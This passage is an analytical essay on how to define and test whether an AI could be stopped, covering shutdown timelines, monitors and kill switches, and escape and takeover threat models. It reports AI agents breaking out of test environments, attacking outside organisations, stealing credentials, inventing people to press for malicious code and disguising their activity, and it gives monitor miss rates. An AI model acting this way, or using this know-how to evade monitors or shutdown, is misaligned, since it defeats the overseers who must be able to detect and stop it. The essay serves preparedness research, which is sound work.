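| Locating AI chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Location tracking built into the chips |
| Monitoring their use | Restrictions at each data centre | Deciding which data centres need monitoring | Monitoring of home computers |
| Preventing spread | Limits on releasing open models | Protecting model weights from theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |

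The gaps in the last column would be serious in an emergency. Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down an AI confined to data centres relatively straightforward, once someone has identified which ones. If it has spread to personal computers, tracking it down might be practically impossible, and they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. Identity checks by cloud companies, banks and online job sites could slow its spread before it got that far.

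Barnett and Scher suggest testing AI models against this limit. A model would be too dangerous to spread if, once anyone could download it, the world could no longer implement an Off Switch. This capability threshold explicitly depends on the defences of the time, and it would rise if governments learned to remove an AI from home computers.

The law and the chain of command matter as much as the equipment. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. The government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but that showed only that it could stop systems controlled by one company. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that governments coordinate with one another and protect employees who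 report problems. These arrangements save time on detection and agreement, but on the strict reading only faster detection and readier containment raise the threshold.

### Making shutdowns easier to survive

Gruetzemacher's second kind of resilience reduces the harm from the response itself. It includes his proposed stocks of food and medicine, and he also mentions backup power and, in cold countries, winter gas supplies. Plans would have to cover a whole nation, and he doubts that governments' existing plans for surviving a disaster are good enough.

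This work can raise the threshold without making anybody better at fighting AI. In the invented table, shutting down the power grids works against AIs up to level 8 but kills 400 million people, so it doesn't count as a defence if the ceiling is ten million deaths. If food stores and generators cut the toll by 97.5%, the shutdown would count, and the threshold would rise from level 6 to level 9, given a window of at least 20 days.

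The benefit of storing food depends on whether the criterion limits the losses people may incur in stopping the AI. Without a limit, the shutdown already counts as a way to stop it, and stored food matters only if people would otherwise be too weak or too few to complete the shutdown. An author who wants the criterion to reflect this kind of preparation should therefore set a limit.

### What makes an AI harder to stop

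British Foreign Office officials once asked Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The answer, in *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make a system hard to switch off, any one of which may be enough:

| Property | Meaning | Effect on an attempt to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people react | Shortens the window |
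| Imperceptibility | People miss its power or its harmful aims | Delays detection |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Gives people more sites to find and disable |
| Dependence | People rely on it for things they value | Makes stopping it more harmful |
| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or the law | Makes each plan less likely to work |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Adds sites and shortens the window |

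Developers have commercial reasons to build fast, reliable systems that customers come to depend on. Ordinary business decisions can therefore make AI harder to stop long before any system tries to resist. Sourbut thinks an AI would have more reason than its developer to pursue concealment, defence and expansion.

Dependence is a property of society as well as of the AI, so an author has to avoid counting it twice. Better code that lets a model escape faster should count towards its capability, while the defence baseline should include facts such as hospitals having thrown out their paper records, which would make shutting the model down kill more people.

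Something harmful at first can become indispensable. Sourbut points out that oxygen from early photosynthesis killed most existing life, yet most living things now need it. Gruetzemacher's "slow capture" resembles what Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whom he cites, call "gradual disempowerment". Besides their skills, people might lose control of their infrastructure or the ability to decide together to turn the systems off. On the strict reading, only losing skills or control of infrastructure lowers the threshold, because the test assumes that people have agreed to act.

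The same distinction applies to affection for AI. Sourbut expects people to resist unplugging AI because they are emotionally attached to it and concerned for its welfare, perhaps as much as because they need it economically. Someone who loves a chatbot may refuse to switch it off, but a test that assumes everyone agrees to act rules out that refusal. The assumption doesn't supply missing skills, so a nurse who has never calculated a dose by hand would still be unable to learn overnight.

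Critch and Krueger worry that people could become physically and mentally weaker if machines did most of their work. They recommend tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills to detect any decline. A more direct criterion would be how long hospitals, power companies and food distributors could keep working with their AI switched off.

Companies already give AI considerable freedom to act. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. A firm can use agents without depending on them if it keeps trained staff who can take the work back. Jackson also expects AI accidents to become routine as companies add agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected.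 If so, people might mistake the first signs of a real loss of control for another ordinary failure.

A defence can also weaken while its description stays the same. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030. If authorities kept track of 99% of it throughout, the untracked 1% in 2030 would equal the world's total supply in 2025. More efficient algorithms would weaken the defence further, because a dangerous AI would need fewer chips.

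### One model in three different years

Suppose a company releases a model in 2030 and never changes it. If the model escaped into cloud regions, it would spread as fast as the AI in the earlier example, doubling every 5 days, and people would have about 33 days to stop it. Detection and verification would again take 17 days, and agreement would take no time on the strict reading.

They could rush to close the cloud regions in 5 days, for a total of 22 days. Or they could spend 20 days moving hospitals and water companies to other systems before disconnecting anything, for a total of 37 days. The limit on deaths is one million.

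| | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the rushed closure | 20,000 | 3 million | 50,000 |
| Is the rushed closure within the ceiling? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the careful closure within the window? | No | No | No |
| Could people stop the model? | Yes | No | Yes |

By 2033, hospitals in this example rely on cloud services for records and prescriptions, and the staff who could work without those services have left. The rushed closure would now kill too many people, and the careful one would take four days too long, so the model has become unstoppable although nobody has altered it. By 2036, hospitals have offline backups and practise using them, so people are once again able to stop the model.

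Alternatively, cloud companies could have solved the problem by checking their customers' identities. If this had slowed the doubling time to 10 days, the window would have been about 66 days, long enough for the careful closure. The 2036 result also assumes that the model didn't escape in 2033. If it had, people might never have had the chance to install the backups.

Critch and Krueger call this kind of change conversion by "external failures". A regulator who approved the model in 2030 would have been right at the time. To stay right, the regulator would have to repeat the assessment when society changed, even if the developer had not updated the model.

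### Three answers to the moving milestone

Someone who wants to forecast AI progress could reasonably complain that this criterion is useless. In the example, unstoppable AI arrives in 2033 because hospitals changed their staffing, and it goes away again because they bought backups.Simple arithmetic shows how far such changes could move the date. Suppose AI capability is at level 4 in 2026 and rises by one level a year, while the threshold in 2026 is level 8. If the threshold stayed there, AI would reach it in 2030. If better defences raised the threshold by half a level a year, AI would reach it after t years, where:

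4 + t = 8 + 0.5t

This gives t = 8, or 2034. If growing dependence instead lowered the threshold by half a level a year, AI would reach it in under three years. If defences improved as fast as AI did, AI would never reach it.

One way to remove this effect is to freeze the baseline at a named year. AI would then meet the criterion when it could overcome the defences that existed at the end of 2026, for example. Karnofsky did something similar when he defined a version of transformative AI by the jobs of 2016, so that later changes in the economy wouldn't change the threshold. With a frozen baseline, the date when AI meets the criterion depends much more on AI and much less on policy, and forecasts from different years are easier to compare.

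A frozen baseline becomes harder to apply as time passes. People judging an AI of 2040 would have to imagine it loose in a world with the institutions of 2026, and decide whether that world also had the data centres and robots of 2026. If they froze the defences but let the number of robots grow, they would describe a world that never existed. The result could also mislead the public, overstating the danger if the real world of 2040 is much better defended than that of 2026, or understating it if that world is much more dependent on AI.

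Assuming the defences that exist at the time suits a regulator better. Someone deciding whether to allow a release in 2030 needs to know what people could do in 2030, and it would be irresponsible to count a shutdown system that nobody had built or to ignore one that worked. The objection that this moves the milestone has little force here, because the regulator is trying to measure danger, which changes as defences change.

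An author could also count any defence that people could build in time. This comes closest to Critch and Krueger's definition, because people who suddenly agreed to stop an AI could also agree to build new tools to do it. Which defences count then depends on how long people have to act. In 33 days they could perhaps disconnect equipment and inspect some data centres, while in ten years they could redesign the world's chips.

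It is hard to estimate what people could build, and optimists could imagine a rescue for almost any case. The readiness grades from Barnett and colleagues suggest a rule for which measures to count. A measure that faces no technological obstacle could count whenever people would have time to install it. One that needs significant effort would count only if people had several years, and one without a prototype would not count at all. This rule is only a starting point, since a measure can be technically simple and still slow. Tracking chip shipments needs no new technology, for instance, but finding millions of chips that companies have already sold could take a long time. Builders would also need electricity and factories, which people might have shut down to contain the AI.

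A forecasting question about AI should use a frozen baseline, while a rule about releasing AI should use the defences of the day. Forecasters could usefully publish the date they expect AI to cross the threshold under each assumption. In the arithmetic example, a date of 2030 with frozen defences and 2034 with the defences of the day would mean that forecasters expected better defences to delay the crossing by four years.

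### Forecasts that change the defences

Suppose forecasters announce a 60% chance that AI will become unstoppable by 2032, and governments respond by building shutdown systems and storing food. If people can still stop every AI in 2032, the forecast will look too pessimistic, though it may have been right about what would have happened without the warning. Critch and Krueger call this the most useful form of pessimism, one that "renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them."

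Forecasters can lose credibility when their warnings help prevent a disaster. Critch and Krueger also fear that unreasonable alarms would lead people to dismiss later ones, and the public may not be able to tell an unreasonable alarm from one that governments acted on. Programmers spent years fixing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

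A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gruetzemacher thinks that researchers have neglected how to manage rogue AI partly because they assume it cannot be managed. If governments believed that no defence could work, they would have little reason to build any, and the threshold would stay low.

Forecasters can reduce these problems by stating what they assume about defences. They might give a 60% chance if governments add nothing to the defences of 2026, and 25% if they build the shutdown systems and food stores. A frozen baseline already includes the first assumption, but it doesn't remove every effect of a warning, because governments might also slow AI development in response.

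At most one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can directly check the estimate for the other. Judges could still score forecasters on parts of the estimates that people can observe in either case, such as how quickly a new model copies itself in a laboratory or how many days network operators need to disconnect their equipment in a drill.

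## Judging the evidence from tests, exercises and incidents

If people shut down an AI and its effects cease, they have shown that they could stop it. One failed attempt doesn't show that they couldn't, because an AI is unstoppable only if every plan open to people would probably fail, and nobody can try every plan.

Even a success applies to one AI at one time, and the same AI might be out of reach a month later. The success may also have been lucky. Suppose a criterion requires a 90% chance of success. A coalition whose real chance was only 50% would still succeed at its first attempt half the time. If observers had only the results to go on, they would need 22 successes in a row to be 90% confident that the coalition met the standard, because one just below it would manage such a run less than 10% of the time:

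0.9²² ≈ 9.8%

People won't get 22 attempts to stop a dangerous AI, but they may know why one attempt worked. For example, if the AI ran in a single building and they stopped it by cutting the power, they would have little need to repeat the attempt.

How much a failure counts depends on how hard people tried. Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that an AI is unstoppable, and assume for simplicity that an unstoppable AI would defeat every attempt. Then an attempt fails. If it was so half-hearted that it would have failed 80% of the time even against a stoppable AI, the probability hardly rises:

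10% ÷ (10% + 90% × 80%) ≈ 12%

If all of humanity had carried out its best plan, which would fail only 10% of the time against a stoppable AI, the same result would mean much more:

10% ÷ (10% + 90% × 10%) ≈ 53%

A second full attempt would raise the probability further, but only if it didn't fail for the same reason as the first.

Observers can also gather evidence before anyone tries to stop an AI, by testing the abilities it would need to resist and timing how fast people respond. Failing one test can be decisive, since an AI that cannot survive the loss of one data centre is stoppable even if it excels at other tasks, such as writing code. Passing separate tests is weaker evidence, because the AI would have to use all those abilities together while people fought back.

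### METR's study of four companies

METR's 2024 analysis considered how far rogue agents might spread. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI companies could stop their own agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents at these companies could begin a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone's approval or knowledge. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them.

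It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026, agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

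These conclusions are about the smallest coalition, the developer alone, but on the strict reading, if the company could have shut the agents down, humanity could have too. An "active investigation" begins only after somebody suspects something, and METR's conclusion doesn't cover how long that would take or what a shutdown would cost the company. It is also a poor guide to whether a stolen model running elsewhere could be shut down.

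METR also knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about what agents try to do, but an AI can be unstoppable even if it has shown no sign of seeking power.

The companies had some influence over what METR could publish, but no right to approve the final report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the study without public notice. Each company could also remove details. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

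The report's age is a bigger problem. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after March and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. The companies' agents are now far more capable, so a finding from March is weak evidence that the companies could still shut down a rogue deployment in December.

### Officials against imaginary AIs

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested people instead of AI. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and eleven of those took part in the same run. Each two-hour run began with a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The organisers did not reveal who was responsible.

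The participants couldn't work out who had attacked them, and their plans depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, such as one against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They could hardly do both, but they found some measures that made sense either way, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

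In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. In all four runs they wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, had examined in a RAND study. They doubted that the United States could shut down its robots and control systems on a large scale, and they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or how much harm disconnecting it would do. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible.

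The exercise is useful evidence about coalitions, because a country cannot join an effort to stop an AI while another member believes that country launched the attack. It also exposed gaps in the 2025 defence baseline, since experienced officials said they had no detailed plan, no reliable way to communicate if the networks failed, and no list of what to switch off.

The exercise is much weaker evidence that such an AI would be unstoppable. The designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide and that nobody would identify them for a week. Participants recommended measures, but the game ended before anyone worked out whether any of them would succeed. If the designers had confined the agents to one company's data centres, the same people might have won easily.

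Players in a different exercise, held in Washington, did carry out a worldwide shutdown. The exercise used *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about companies racing to build superhuman AI. According to one participant, an AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally, which took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players thought it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody eventually. They had also shut down the other AIs that might have helped them find it.

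The players had largely contained the AI without neutralising it, and they judged for themselves that they had lost. The game stopped there, so its outcome can't be judged by a criterion that accepts ten years of containment. It still illustrates two choices. A shutdown that takes months may come too late, and a coalition that switches off every AI loses whatever help its own AI tools could have given.

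Neither game measured how long a shutdown would take or how likely it was to work, because the organisers and players had to supply those figures themselves. Repeating the same script a hundred times would reveal more about how officials argue, but not about how hard an AI is to stop. A game can, however, raise a question that planners had overlooked, such as what to do if nobody knows whether the attacker is China or an AI.

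### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The incidents of 2026 provide some examples of real delays. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models.

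In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced together the dates from a talk by OpenAI. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages on an internal system since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the credentials they had stolen, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw they had used, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. They later took control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours after first gaining access to its systems.

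Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the attackers were its own models.

The clean-up of 4 July failed within four days, but this is weak evidence that the agents were unstoppable. OpenAI had removed their tools and messages but left agents working, and it did not yet know how far the problem went. The clean-up was closer to the half-hearted attempt in the example than to a full one. If the staff had known everything, they could presumably have halted the training.

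OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

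In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found AI agents taking action against real people and organisations.

| Models | How people noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in training | An outage at OpenAI, then a break-in at Hugging Face | Both companies cancelled stolen credentials |
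| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's review, seven months later | No known intervention |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's July review | No known intervention |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's July review | A public software library automatically removed the model's harmful package |
| Anthropic research model | Anthropic's July review | The model stopped once it concluded that its target was real |
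| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | A security alert about unusual data transfers | Staff ended all the runs |

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The activity began on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

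At AISI, detection took up to three days and shutdown took an hour. Anthropic's delays were longer, although each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours. These cases suggest that a developer trying to act in time would gain far more from faster detection than from faster shutdown. But AISI was stopping programs on its own machines, and a coalition trying to stop copies around the world would need much longer.

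Ending the runs did not undo everything the agents had done. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. One agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's test was available for only about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In each case, people would still have had part of the process to deal with after deleting the AI.

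Outsiders helped with the defence without knowing that they were up against an AI. A volunteer maintaining the software project refused the malicious code, and the public library's ordinary security checks removed the harmful package. These routine practices belong in the defence baseline. However, AISI warned that in several cases the defence succeeded only narrowly and depended on an alert person, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

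The research model that stopped by itself is even less reassuring. When Anthropic reran it from different points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack, so it stopped in the original run partly by luck. That run also didn't test whether people could have made the model stop.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's case in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could make models harder to monitor, which would delay detection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that the institute has since worked extensively to isolate and monitor its tests.

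None of these incidents tested whether people could stop an AI that was trying to survive. The models were pursuing the tasks they had been set, on computers that their testers could switch off. Anthropic found no concealment and no cooperation between agents in its four cases. The OpenAI agents did cooperate, and an agent in AISI's test disguised its earlier activity when somebody challenged it, but neither behaviour prevented a shutdown once staff understood what was happening. Stopping these models also caused little disruption, mostly some cancelled tests.

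The record is also biased towards AIs that people could catch, because an AI that escaped and hid successfully would not appear in it. Even a developer with complete transcripts took seven months to find the January incident, and no developer has transcripts of what a stolen copy does on somebody else's computer.

### When a government ordered a stop

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is better evidence about politics. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to end all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

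Rozenshtein says this happened within hours, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts it a day later. Either way, a government and a cooperating company ended public access to two leading models almost at once.

They managed this without agreeing that there was a danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On the practical reading, an order can therefore replace agreement, at least where one side has legal power over the other.

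That power had limits. Rozenshtein considered the government's legal authority plausible, but thought it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A less cooperative company might have kept its models running while it argued the point in court. The shutdown was global partly because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it could have, it could have obeyed the letter and left both models running for Americans.

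The order also harmed people outside the dispute. Chatham House noted that it shut out foreign employees of US companies and people defending the computer networks of allied countries. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source warned that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. These harms are real but tiny compared with those of a network shutdown. The models were also new, so customers had probably had little time to become dependent on them. Withdrawing a system that hospitals had relied on for five years would be a harder test.

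The stop was also short. The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, and both models were fully back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The stop would fail any criterion that requires it to last a month or more, although the government chose to end it and no AI broke out of it.

The episode tested none of the things that would make an AI hard to stop. The models did not resist, and customers reached them only through Anthropic, so the company could withdraw access without having to find and delete any copies. If the models had been free to download, the Commerce Department would have had no single company to write to.

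### Kill switches inside companies

Companies are building faster ways to stop their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI cannot be shut off at a single point because it runs across many computers. Developers instead combine systems that detect suspicious behaviour with ways to halt an agent and cut off its resources.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its rules. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The deadline limits how long they can spend verifying a threat and agreeing what to do before the activity is paused. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

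OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a 30-minute rule, that would have left ample time. But OpenAI was judging the system by an incident it had already studied, and the same monitoring might miss a different attack.

Figures from Anthropic show how much detection can vary. It tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and caught only 8 of them every time. It must therefore have caught the remaining 12 between one and nine times each, which gives these lower and upper limits for the share of all 400 trials in which it worked:

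(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23%

(8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%

A 30-minute response does not help in the trials where nobody receives an alert. Repeating the checks would help with the 12 attacks that the monitoring sometimes caught, but perhaps not with the 20 it always missed.

Those figures come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and the company has since added defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a tool that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic checked its newer monitors against its own incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

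MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" to businesses that use AI agents. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Because staff can stop a single agent, a false alarm disrupts less work and they have less reason to hesitate. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim applies to agents working through accounts the switch controls, but a copy running on a stolen computer would not need those accounts.

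The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed a more ambitious switch in 2024. AI chips would work only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence would stop whatever was running on them, wherever they were. This would extend the coalition's reach far beyond one company. But manufacturers would have to make the existing technology harder to tamper with, and countries with access to the chips would have to ensure that all the most advanced ones included it.

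Drills would test all these switches better than reconstructions of old incidents do. A company could ask an outside team to hide a harmless agent in its systems without warning the staff on duty, then record how long the staff took to find it and shut it down. The result would be weak evidence about an AI cleverer than the outside team. But the drill would measure detection as well as shutdown, and the company could repeat it 22 times, which it couldn't do with an attempt to stop a dangerous AI.

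## Writing the criterion and applying it to three cases

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI would be. Half were experts concerned about the risk, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One question was whether AI could evade attempts to shut it down. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

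### A real question about evading shutdown

The question was whether METR (called ARC Evals at the time) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The rules also required the models to be able to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment.

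The rules did not specify who would make these attempts, how hard they would try or for how long. One reader of the study asked whether it would be enough for an AI to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that new copies started whenever one company closed an account, or whether it would have to break into private, secure computing clusters and run across them. Breaking into the clusters would be far harder, and human hackers would need a whole team of engineers to do it. The rented copies could survive a single company's efforts to stop them, but perhaps not an order from several governments to every cloud company.

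The concerned group's median forecast was 25%, with answers from 3% to 60%. The sceptics' median was 1%, with answers from 0.0001% to 25%. Some of the variation came from different readings of the question. Zoe, a concerned participant (the names are pseudonyms), thought an AI would have to hide or defend its copies. She gave a low probability because cloud computers keep logs that investigators could follow. Ash, a sceptic, gave a relatively high probability because an AI might meet the conditions "in an underwhelming way". Wesley wrote that his view of what a "yes" would mean varied "massively" depending on what counted as resisting shutdown.

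Participants also drew opposite conclusions from a "yes". Kim, a sceptic, would have raised the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a lasting collapse) from 0.02% to 5%. Ume, who was concerned, would have lowered it from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI that let testers see these abilities would probably be well-intentioned.

Even so, this was the study's best question for bringing the two groups closer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair of opponents. Clearer wording might have closed more of it.

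The question is about AI outside a controlled environment, and such an AI needs much less than high robustness to survive the closure of one cloud account. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could not make rogue deployments highly robust therefore doesn't settle the question.

### A template and three versions

A criterion that avoids these gaps could use this sentence:

An AI is prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, if left alone, it would within [horizon] change the Earth at least as much as humanity has. Second, [coalition], with [agreement] and [information] and using [defences], would have less than a [probability] chance of halting that change within [deadline] of [starting point] and keeping it halted for [holding period], while causing no more harm than [ceiling].

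All three versions below use a horizon of 50 years, starting when the AI first acts without permission. They require a 90% chance of success and a holding period of ten years. Containment counts as halting the change if it lasts those ten years.

| Slot | Strict version | Middle version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Everyone alive before the deadline | Any group of G20 governments, with the companies they can command | The developer and its own government |
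| Agreement | Complete from the start, including on the means | Whatever they would really reach | Whatever they would really reach |
| Information | Everyone knows about the AI from the start | Whatever they would find out | Whatever they would find out |
| Deadline | 10 years | 6 months | 7 days |
| Ceiling | Any harm that humanity would survive | 2 million deaths | $10 billion in losses and no deaths |
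| Defences | Existing ones and any that people could build in time | Existing ones | Existing ones |

The middle ceiling of two million deaths equals the toll invented for an internet shutdown in the earlier examples, so a temporary shutdown is just within the limit. The strict version comes closest to Critch and Krueger's definition, though they set no deadline. The second half of the strict version tests whether everyone alive, fully informed and in complete agreement, would have at least a 90% chance of halting the change within ten years and keeping it halted for ten more, by any means that humanity would survive.

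If the developer is based in a G20 country, an AI that is unstoppable under the strict version is also unstoppable under the other two. This holds only because the middle version lets any group of governments act without waiting for the rest.

### Three invented cases

**The confined model.** A powerful model runs in eight data centres owned by one company. It has begun to pursue its own aims and would need 60 days to get a copy out. Staff would take 12 days to notice, 2 to verify the problem, and 1 to agree on a response and cut the power. The shutdown would cost $4 billion and have a 97% chance of working.

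**The scattered copies.** About 20,000 copies of a modest model run on stolen and rented computers in 60 countries and take $5 billion a year through fraud. They cannot get enough computers to grow further. If people removed most of them, the rest would double every 10 days until there were 20,000 again.

**The indispensable economy.** AI systems from hundreds of companies run 70% of the world's production, including most of its food, power and medicine. Output is growing by 15% a year. The off switches can shut the systems down within a day, but using them would kill three billion people in the following year. Handing the work back to people would take 15 years and cause a million deaths.

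| Case | Strict version | Middle version | Loose version | Would it transform the Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined model | Stoppable | Stoppable | Unstoppable | Yes |
| Scattered copies | Stoppable | Unstoppable | Unstoppable | No |
| Indispensable economy | Stoppable | Unstoppable | Unstoppable | Yes |

To be prepotent, an AI has to be unstoppable and transform the Earth. The confined model is therefore prepotent only under the loose version, and the economy is prepotent under the middle and loose versions. The scattered copies are not prepotent under any version.

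The company would stop the confined model after 15 days, 45 days before a copy could get out. The loose version counts the model as unstoppable only because it sets a 7-day deadline. That result might be a useful warning about the company's slow detection, but it wouldn't mean that humanity had lost control. Starting the clock at the first alert would fix this, since the staff would then need only 3 days. A well-hidden AI still wouldn't pass as stoppable, because late detection would lower the chance of success. If staff took 70 days to notice, for example, a copy would already have escaped.

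For the scattered copies, the developer and its government could find perhaps 30% in a week. In six months, a group of governments could remove 99%, but that would leave 200 copies, which would become 20,000 again in about 66 days:

10 × log₂(20,000 ÷ 200) ≈ 66 days

Repeated campaigns could keep the number of active copies down, but never to zero. A temporary internet shutdown would only interrupt them. Under the strict version, the owners of all the computers would cooperate and have ten years to wipe or replace every machine. Suppose this gives them a 92% chance of success, just above the 90% they need.

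Under the strict version, people could stop the indispensable economy by switching it off and letting three billion people die. This plan is allowed because the other five billion or so would survive. Under the middle version, switching it off would cause 1,500 times as many deaths as the ceiling permits, and the gradual handover would take far longer than six months. If the middle version's deadline were 20 years, the handover would qualify and the economy would count as stoppable.

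The loose version is also hard to apply to this case because hundreds of companies built the systems. Any one company and its government could switch off only that company's systems. A criterion meant to cover such cases should therefore name a coalition that doesn't depend on who built the AI.

Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers would not help here, although he counts overdependence among the accidental losses of control they are meant for. Disconnecting the systems would itself kill people. Trained staff and stored food would help much more.

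The economy would become unstoppable even under the strict version if the AI could keep its power stations running against everyone's wishes, for example with robots that guarded and repaired them.

### Checking the size of the change

The scattered copies show why a criterion has to test both halves of the definition. Governments might never get rid of them, so a forecasting question about shutdown alone could resolve "yes" because of them. But their $5 billion a year is about 0.005% of a $100 trillion world economy, which makes them a lasting nuisance rather than a change comparable to farming and industry.

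The table shows whether people could end the copies' activity. Critch and Krueger apply their unstoppability clause only to a "transformative impact", so it doesn't apply to these copies, whose impact isn't transformative. Checking the size of the change first is therefore quicker. The answer could change if the copies obtained a better model and began to build things.

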